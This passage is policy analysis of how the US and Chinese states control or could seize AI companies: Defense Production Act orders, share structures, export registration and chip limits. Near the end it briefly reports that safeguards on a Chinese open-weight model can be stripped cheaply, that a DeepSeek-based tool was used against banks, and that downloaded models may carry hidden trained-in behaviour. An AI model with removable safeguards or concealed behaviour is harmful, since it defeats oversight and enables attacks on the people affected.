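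Even if the Pentagon declines to buy Claude from Anthropic, the military could end up depending on it, because contractors build it into other products. The government therefore needs some way to keep an unwanted supplier out of its subcontracts. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has formally barred. Those rules normally give a company notice and a chance to respond, which makes them slower, but they do not require the government to call an American company a national security threat.

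The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That company can still refuse, but only if it can afford to lose the government's business and perhaps that of the government's contractors. If Hegseth had carried out his other threat and invoked the Defense Production Act, Anthropic might not have been able to refuse even if it accepted those losses.

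## Could a government take over an AI company, and would that be wise?

The US government could probably take over an AI company if Congress authorised it and the Treasury paid the owners. A president who acted alone would have a much weaker legal case. Short of seizure, officials can pressure a company's directors, buy some of its shares or order it to fill government contracts. They did or threatened to do each of these in 2025 and 2026.

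### Pressure on the board

In November 2026 President Trump helped Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Huang had resigned less than two weeks earlier after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. He denied to the board that the relationship was improper. Days before his return, Nvidia's chair had said the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump publicly called for Huang's return on a Sunday, and the board reinstated him the next day (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

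Much of the work happened in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. Vance secured two assurances the directors needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat, and that he was not facing criminal charges. Nvidia confirmed in its announcement that the board had received input from "senior levels" of the government and relied on it in judging the security risk.

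No statute lets a president choose a company's chief executive. Directors make that decision, and Nvidia's directors could have refused. But the government licenses Nvidia's exports to China and was investigating whether the company had misled investors, so the board had reasons to go along even if nobody threatened it.

The episode is still weaker evidence of state power than it looks, because investors wanted Huang back too. Nvidia's shares had their biggest rally in decades on the news. The administration may only have removed an obstacle that its own officials' suspicions had helped create. A harder test came in August 2025, when Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan kept his job, but about two weeks later Intel agreed to make the government a shareholder.

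### Government shareholdings

The US government bought about 10% of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it gained a stake in Intel's profits but little formal control.

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 companies by June 2026. On June 5 Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately suggesting something similar to officials for months. A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund with votes, board seats and dividends.

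A company can sell shares to the government as to any other investor, so a voluntary sale mainly requires Congress to fund the purchase. Sanders's plan would not require the company's consent, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that it would violate the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". Calling the seizure a tax would not solve this problem, because the plan aims to transfer control as well as raise revenue. Trump's method of obtaining stakes through subsidies and regulatory pressure also raises legal objections, but it is less obviously unconstitutional because the company formally agrees.

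Anthropic needs such a deal less than Intel did. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock market listing in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). OpenAI may be more receptive, since its internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. A public stake in a company losing that much could turn into a bailout. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

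### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, dates from the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, make a company accept government contracts, and control how it distributes goods and services. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government routinely uses the power to prioritise its orders in defence procurement, but that presidents have barely used the power over distribution since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper.

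The legality of an order would depend on what it demanded. The Pentagon could almost certainly make Anthropic serve it before other customers. It would have more difficulty demanding Claude without the contract's bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Government lawyers would argue that this was the same model on different terms. Anthropic would reply that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government.

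An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests would be even harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Forced retraining could also raise a free speech problem if courts regard a developer's choices about its model as expression. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, but the government was relying on a much vaguer law than the Act.

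Breaking an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can happen within days. A threat alone may also make the company give in first. The Act was due to expire in September 2026, but Trump invoked it on October 22 to expand oil production, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

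Even a successful order would leave the company with its owners. The original Act of 1950 allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Act could still make a developer work for the government, but it could not transfer the developer's shares. If another law did, the Takings Clause would still require the government to pay for them. These limits are a problem for the journalist Spencer Ackerman, whose *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls the Act "the lever of victory", because he wants the state to confiscate AI companies and give their owners nothing.

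### Seizure and the steel mills

A president has tried to take over an industry without Congress before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no such power. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, which Truman had not met. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. The majority held that being commander in chief did not entitle a president to seize private property at home to keep factories running.

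Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Congress has not authorised the seizure of AI companies. A president could claim that a dangerous model was a worse emergency than a steel strike, but Truman lost in 1952 even though the country was at war and needed steel for weapons.

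Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks before he had to give them back. In that time, a government could copy a frontier model's weights many times. A court could order officials to return the company and destroy the copies, but it would have trouble checking that none remained. An unlawful seizure could therefore give the government lasting control of one model, though not the ability to build its successor.

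If Congress authorised a seizure, the Constitution would barely limit what the government could take, provided it paid. AI companies already invoke the Takings Clause against much smaller intrusions. Lawfare recounts xAI's claim that a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data took its trade secrets without compensation.

### How two shares could control Anthropic

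Taking over a frontier developer would be expensive, unless the government could pay only for control. Keith Porcaro's November 2026 essay, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, begins with an imaginary company that has 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or it could take 51% for $102 million and, as majority shareholder, replace the directors and managers. The remaining shareholders might claim that the government had in effect taken their property too, but they would struggle to prove it if the business carried on much as before.

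Now suppose the company also has two special shares. One appoints most of the directors and the other carries 50.1% of the votes, but neither has any claim on profits. The ordinary shares are still worth $200 million in total. A government that took 51% of them would pay $102 million and could lose every shareholder vote. If it took the two special shares instead, it would control the company and owe their holders only what a court thought control was worth.

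Anthropic's share structure, as its filing for the listing sets it out, closely resembles this second company:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | At most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on nearly all stockholder matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
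| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when it listed. At that price, the government would have to pay roughly $714 billion for a 51% stake, and the founders could still outvote it. If the government held only the Class T share, it could replace most of the board. But Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the government would want the Class F share as well. With both shares, it could choose every director and decide nearly every stockholder vote.

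Nobody knows what the two shares would cost. Porcaro expects a court to award more than nothing but possibly far less than $1.4 trillion. Non-voting shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, trade only slightly below its ordinary voting shares, which suggests that investors don't pay much for votes. But Alphabet's ordinary voters cannot outvote its founders, and a court would have good reason to value votes that bring control more highly. If it valued control at 5% of Anthropic, the government would pay $70 billion, about a tenth of the cost of buying 51% of the company.

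Other shareholders would demand compensation too. Porcaro thinks their case might be weak, because Anthropic's directors may already put the company's public purpose ahead of profit, and the company warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. But investors accepted that risk from trustees and founders whose aims they could read about, not from a government running the company for the benefit of its army, and a court might see a government takeover as a different kind of loss.

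The Class F share might also not last. It disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If that rule still applied after a seizure, the founders could resign and end the government's voting majority about three months later. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the government would still control most of the board. The government could try to change the rules before the 90 days ran out, but the founders would sue.

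Porcaro considers a seizure unlikely soon. Congress would probably have to approve it, so legislators could also decide how much to pay, and they might prefer a generous price to years of lawsuits. Still, the structure the founders designed to protect the company's mission from investors may have made the company easier for a government to take over.

### A new national project

A government could instead start its own project. In the United States, Congress would have to fund it, but nobody would have to give up a company. The obstacles are practical, since companies have already ordered most of the chips and employ most of the researchers.

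Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would overcome these obstacles. In a chapter called "The Project", he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of programme to build superintelligence, with a few hundred leading researchers working in a secure facility. He did not think this required outright nationalisation, because the developers and cloud companies might join a joint venture more or less voluntarily and could work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does with the Pentagon. His main reasons were that private companies could not keep their secrets from China and that nobody should want a chief executive to command a superintelligence.

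No such project existed in early December 2026, though the forecast could still come true. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The article describes this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

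### How the soft nationalisation forecast has held up

Other researchers replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024 with the idea of soft nationalisation. They argued that the US government would come to see frontier AI as vital to national security but would seldom need to own the developers. It could monitor them, restrict who they sell to, vet their staff, impose security rules, buy their services or take minority stakes, and add more of these controls as its concerns grew. Full nationalisation would be a last resort, because frontier AI is closely tied to some of the world's richest companies and a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance.

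The forecast was right about ownership. Every leading American developer was still privately owned at the end of 2026, although the government had decided who could use Mythos 5 and had persuaded OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The forecast was also right that Washington would avoid slowing AI development without an agreement that included China. The 2026 measures delayed releases but did not limit the size of training runs.

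Government control arrived sooner than forecast. One scenario illustrating the argument put a medium degree of control in late 2029, after a Chinese military breakthrough, but the Commerce Department was approving lists of customers by June 2026, after a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. In the forecast, the government would also choose its tools to suit a security problem, which is inconsistent with Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic.

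Another weakness is that almost any regulation can count as soft nationalisation, so the forecast could hardly be wrong. A stricter test is whether the government changed a decision the company would otherwise have made. The withdrawal of Fable 5 easily meets this test, but the voluntary testing agreements that developers had already signed do not, and neither does the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic kept its two bans.

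An article in the Cairo Review predicts that government control will grow in stages. The government first monitors what developers are doing, then attaches conditions to training and release, and then brings developers into classified work and directs some of their capacity. A full takeover would become likely only in a crisis or if those measures failed. By the end of 2026, the United States had some of these conditions in place but few settled rules for imposing them. The article lists four events that could lead the government to take more control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a sudden Chinese advance.

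### Accountability and concentrated power

Some heads of AI companies doubt that they should be in charge. Amodei told a television interviewer in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making the decisions about AI, Quartz reported. When another interviewer asked why the government should not take over Anthropic, he answered that governments had helped to build almost every earlier major technology and that he would not have chosen private development, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. But he does not want the government to have sole control either. He prefers some form of joint governance (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*), which would also let him keep his job.

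Ackerman draws a stronger conclusion from the same discomfort. He calls ownership of AI a question of sovereignty and thinks the public should not have to trust executives who say their own products might kill people. He points out that Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He treats these thresholds as permission to cause any lesser harm. That is unfair, because a company could still face lawsuits or prosecution for smaller harms. But he reasonably objects that a company helped write the threshold for its own regulation.

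The case against public control also begins with the risk of concentrated power. The Volokh Conspiracy advises Sanders's supporters not to create powers over the AI industry that they would fear in the hands of politicians like Trump. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, leans against a single project, mainly because rival developers check one another. A merged project would have no domestic competitor to expose its abuses or offer an alternative, and insiders trying to seize power would have to win over fewer people.

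Public ownership makes AI accountable only if someone can hold the officials in charge to account. A public agency created by Congress, with open budgets and decisions that judges could review, would probably be more accountable than Amodei or Altman, but a president who influences companies through private calls would not be. Vance's conversations with Huang and Nvidia's board involved no congressional vote or public hearing, and citizens learned about them afterwards from anonymous sources.

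### Security and racing

A single project would have fewer buildings, networks and employees to protect than five competing companies, and intelligence agencies could help guard it. This is a serious advantage, because AI companies could not reliably withstand the best state hackers in 2025. But Forethought was unsure that centralising would improve security overall. A national project would be a more valuable target, and creating one might prompt China to attack earlier and harder than it would if companies were in charge.

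The effect of a takeover on the race between AI companies depends on how many of them the government takes over. If it seized only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would keep competing with the government-owned company. Combining all of them into one project would stop the race inside the United States. The project's managers could then delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a domestic rival.

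The people running a national project might still feel rushed by China. The Cairo Review argues that the more closely American developers work with the state, the more reason Beijing has to treat them as part of a military programme and to pull its own developers closer. A national project could therefore replace a commercial race with a military one. The project might work better if Washington negotiated with Beijing first, since one project would be easier to include in an agreement than five companies.

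### Would the researchers stay?

After a takeover, the government would have a model's weights but might not be able to build the next model. The blogger jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that developers have no fixed recipe for a frontier model. Researchers work from incomplete evidence, make risky choices about training runs and often cannot explain why an experiment succeeded. Much of what the government wanted would therefore be knowledge held by researchers who could resign.

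Security rules could drive out some of those people even if they wanted to stay. According to Lawfare, a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American developers out of their own companies' best models. A classified project would need exemptions for many of them, and each exemption would weaken the security meant to justify the project. If the government offered generous pay and left the existing managers in place, it would lose fewer researchers but also change less about who makes the decisions.

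Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects public ownership to slow AI down for another reason. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery in which many companies try different ideas and customers show which ones work. Under public ownership, officials would instead have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He applies this criticism to minority stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

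Thierer sees the loss of speed as a drawback, whereas people who fear that AI is advancing too fast to control may welcome it. But they should want the whole industry to slow down, and a clumsy takeover would slow only one company. The company's researchers could move to a competitor within weeks, and the government would have paid for a developer that was falling behind.

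## How far does the Chinese state control China's AI companies?

The Chinese state can stop its AI companies from doing almost anything, and it rarely needs to take one over to do so. A developer needs permission to offer a model to the public and may have party members and state investors inside the company. The state can also block a foreign sale after the developer has signed it. It is much less able to get its companies the best AI chips, which are what they lack most, because the suppliers must follow American export rules.

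### Permits, party organisations and state money

Under rules that took effect on August 15, 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials also check that the model's answers comply with political censorship rules. The search company Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until August 31, after it had approval.

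The Communist Party also works inside the companies. Chinese law requires firms to let party members organise at work, and large firms usually have a party committee. The committee has little formal power in a private company, but it gives officials direct contact with the managers. In April 2018 regulators closed a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, which now develops the Doubao models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen party work in the company.

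The state sometimes takes a "golden share", a tiny stake with special rights. In April 2021, state-backed investors bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to name one of its three directors. The other two can outvote that director, who still learns what the company is planning.

Larger investments give the state a different kind of influence, because a company that will need more money later has a reason to please its current investors. In March 2025 Zhipu, a developer known abroad as Z.ai, raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors including funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. Developers can also raise private money. DeepSeek, whose low-cost R1 model made Chinese AI famous in early 2025, reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax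 clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

Segal describes another instrument, military-civil fusion, which is China's plan for quickly moving technologies with both civilian and military uses to the armed forces. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's military and put it on the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a license before selling to it. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. An accusation from Washington is weaker evidence of how fusion works in practice than a Chinese military contract would be.

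Officials can also stop AI researchers from leaving China, which makes it hard for them to take jobs in places like California. In early 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid trips to the United States. By mid-2026 China had extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

### The order to unwind the Manus sale

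Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta announced that it was buying the company. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, China's state planning agency ordered Meta in April 2026 to unwind the $2 billion purchase. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

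The buyer, Meta, was American and the company it bought had its headquarters in Singapore, so China had less legal authority over the deal than it would have had over a sale in Beijing. It could still make refusal expensive for Meta, which sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese exporters. But reversing a sale is harder than blocking one, because even if Meta gave back the shares, its engineers would keep whatever they had learned about the product in the meantime.

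In early June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. That should help them act before the next such deal closes.

### From the July talks to the October draft

In the month before July 8, China's commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, though these might apply only to future releases. One source said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

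Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos and feared that Washington might use it against China. A roundtable of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a strict response in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would have to stay unpublished or inside China.

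The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on October 16 was milder. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Global Times is a state newspaper, and most of the experts it quotes praise the draft.

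Other technologies would need a license, including some designs for advanced AI chips, AI that helps find software flaws, and models of any size trained on a less sensitive class of "important data". Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, adds that the license requirement could also cover models with certain world-leading capabilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, including its weights). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. Officials can easily check a model's parameter count, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

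Public consultation on the draft ran until November 15, but one part applied immediately. From October 16, exporters had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring any technology on the list, and those who had already begun a transfer had to register too. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, according to Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (凤凰网, 2026). Companies must register if they sell the technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership. The last condition would cover another start-up like Manus, provided it had not already left China.

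On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), another Reuters report, calls this state approval and notes that neither company replied to requests for comment. "Approval" may be too strong a word, because the ministry had described registration as a way to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks, and people around the world were already using DeepSeek's models.

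Registration may still help the companies. Ifeng's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Overseas* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told the same reporters that companies used to have to guess where the limits were and often held back to be safe.

### Using a model and transferring it

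The October draft depends on a distinction between letting a foreigner use a model and moving the technology out of China. Suppose a Brazilian insurer wants a Chinese model that is on the restricted list. The treatment depends on where the model runs and who operates it:

| How the insurer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It sends requests to the developer through a website, an app or an API (a connection between programs) | Not a technology export |
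| It runs a lightweight version on its own devices | Not a technology export |
| It uses a copy in the developer's own cloud outside China | An export, with an automatic license |
| It installs the full model on its own servers | An export that needs a license |
| It downloads weights that the developer has published | The developer gets an automatic license to publish; no control afterward |

Beijing can order a developer to cut off an online customer, but it cannot recall a copy that the customer runs itself. This explains the lighter treatment of a cloud run by the Chinese developer. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June order treated both cases alike, requiring a license even for foreigners who only used Fable 5 online.

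The distinction is hard to reconcile with open release. Publishing a model's weights transfers more than any private license could, and to everyone at once, yet the ministry promises that companies can go ahead with such exports almost as soon as they report them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. The state can therefore stop an open model only before release, and it has said that it will normally allow the release.

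Commercial interest is a likely reason that Chinese models are published. A Chinese developer with too few chips can't serve millions of foreign customers itself, but it can publish a model for them to run on their own computers. Offering a model only online wouldn't fully protect it, since a foreign competitor could still use that access to distil it.

### Is the party in command?

Segal argues that the Communist Party is in command, in the sense that it sets long-term strategy and directs private effort toward the government's goals. He considers the stability of this arrangement one of China's competitive advantages.

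Much of what happened in 2026 supports the claim that Beijing can command China's AI companies. It ordered a foreign company to reverse a completed purchase, and it made exporters register before it had settled the rules. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have defied a direct order and stayed in business. None has publicly refused its government and then sued it, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

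But companies also do much that the state has not ordered. Manus and other start-ups moved abroad, and the state investigated them only after they had gone. Developers still want foreign chips, although Beijing would like them to buy Chinese ones. Companies probably influenced the October draft as well. In July officials were discussing limits on foreigners' access to the best models, but the October draft exempted online access, which is how a developer with enough computers earns money abroad. The ministry said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. The exemption suited Alibaba and DeepSeek well, though the ministry may have changed its mind for other reasons.

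Outsiders often cannot tell whether a Chinese company is following an order or guessing what officials would like. In July 2026 a commission that advises the US Congress visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and leading Chinese technology companies did not meet it. Analysts saw this as a sign that Beijing was being more selective in its AI diplomacy (Razdan 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The companies may have had instructions, or they may have decided for themselves that a meeting could only cause trouble. If companies restrain themselves this way, the party has more control than its written rules suggest.

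The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the closeness between state and companies that Segal calls an advantage will slow China down, because loyalty displaces competence. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that China increasingly directs licenses, credit and contracts to politically reliable conglomerates. In his account, firms without strong connections tend to be the most innovative, but they have little legal protection if politics turns against them. He gives DeepSeek as an example.

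Frey's magazine essay relies on one famous company, which is weak evidence for a general pattern. Zhipu is a strong counterexample. It had taken state money by early 2025, and its 2026 model, GLM-5.2, came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek is also no longer a clear case of a company without state connections. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended Xi Jinping's meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, a month after R1 appeared, and DeepSeek was one of the first two companies to complete the new registration. If Frey is right, DeepSeek should become more cautious and less inventive as it gets closer to the state.

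Frey's account of where R1 came from is better supported. The party has great power over successful companies, but it does not seem to have picked out DeepSeek before the company succeeded.

### What the state cannot supply

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make them. China's main domestic supplier is Huawei. Its Ascend chips are the usual alternative to Nvidia's, but Chinese developers dislike using Ascend. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

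Huawei also can't make enough chips. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, giving it eleven times as much in total, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

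A government can fund a data centre and build power stations for it, but it can't make the chips inside more efficient by decree. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is based on satellite images, the site's cooling equipment and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's fleet needed at the end of 2025.

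Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The record capacity for a single site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, Horinger will by then have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity.

Chinese companies fill part of the gap with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that these equalled about eight Horingers at the end of 2025. Accusations about particular companies are harder to check. The Washington Times (2025) reported a House committee's claim that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them under export restrictions.

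Washington could also narrow the gap by licensing more sales of Nvidia's H200, which does about as many calculations per second as the H100. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would equal about 37 Horingers.

Renting Nvidia chips in a third country is simpler for a Chinese developer than smuggling them, because the chips never enter China and a ban on shipping them there does not apply. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that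 the rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licenses for five additional countries.

BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The wording of the statement suggests disagreement inside the US government, though neither BIS nor the White House has to explain it.

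The rule will be hard to enforce, because data centre operators see only an account and a payment, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered elsewhere. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, just to find out how companies evade the existing controls. If the rule succeeds, it could also give Beijing more control over Chinese developers, which Washington would not welcome. Developers that lose their rented Nvidia chips will have to rely more on Huawei and on data centres in China, where Beijing has more say over who gets the machines.

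So far, a shortage of chips has not left Chinese models far behind. It has a greater effect on how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve, which gives developers another reason to publish their models' weights.

### Chinese models in American companies

In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their announcement, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), already referred to "illicit techniques" that Chinese developers used to extract capabilities from American models. The committees received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and published their findings in November.

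The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn the model's origin. The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. They see open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and believe the risks grow as the models improve.

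These authors belong to the US Congress, which makes them a party to the rivalry with China. They described the threat before they had investigated it, and their recommendations include support for American competitors. Some of their evidence is also in a classified annex. Their finding that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on price and performance is therefore the most believable, because it embarrasses their own side.

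The claim of a deliberate strategy has some support in Chinese documents. According to the committees, China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of tying foreign users closely to Chinese technology. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also have ordinary business reasons to publish cheap models, and the October draft would require a license to release the largest ones openly, though the license would be automatic. CNAS (2026) distinguishes the party's direct use of Chinese AI systems from a dependence that spreads through open release and low prices "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Most of what the committees describe could be this second kind of influence.

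The chairmen are only partly right to compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. A phone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, but an American company can run a downloaded model on its own servers with no connection to China. If Beijing banned further releases, the company would keep its copy and lose only access to later versions. The copy might still have unwanted behaviour that the developer had trained into it, which ordinary tests can miss.

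The committees' most worrying evidence concerns cyberattacks rather than dependence. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that Anthropic had kept from general release. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committees' first recommendation, an American alternative, might win customers away from Chinese developers, but hackers would keep the copies they have already downloaded.

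## What power do states without leading AI companies have?

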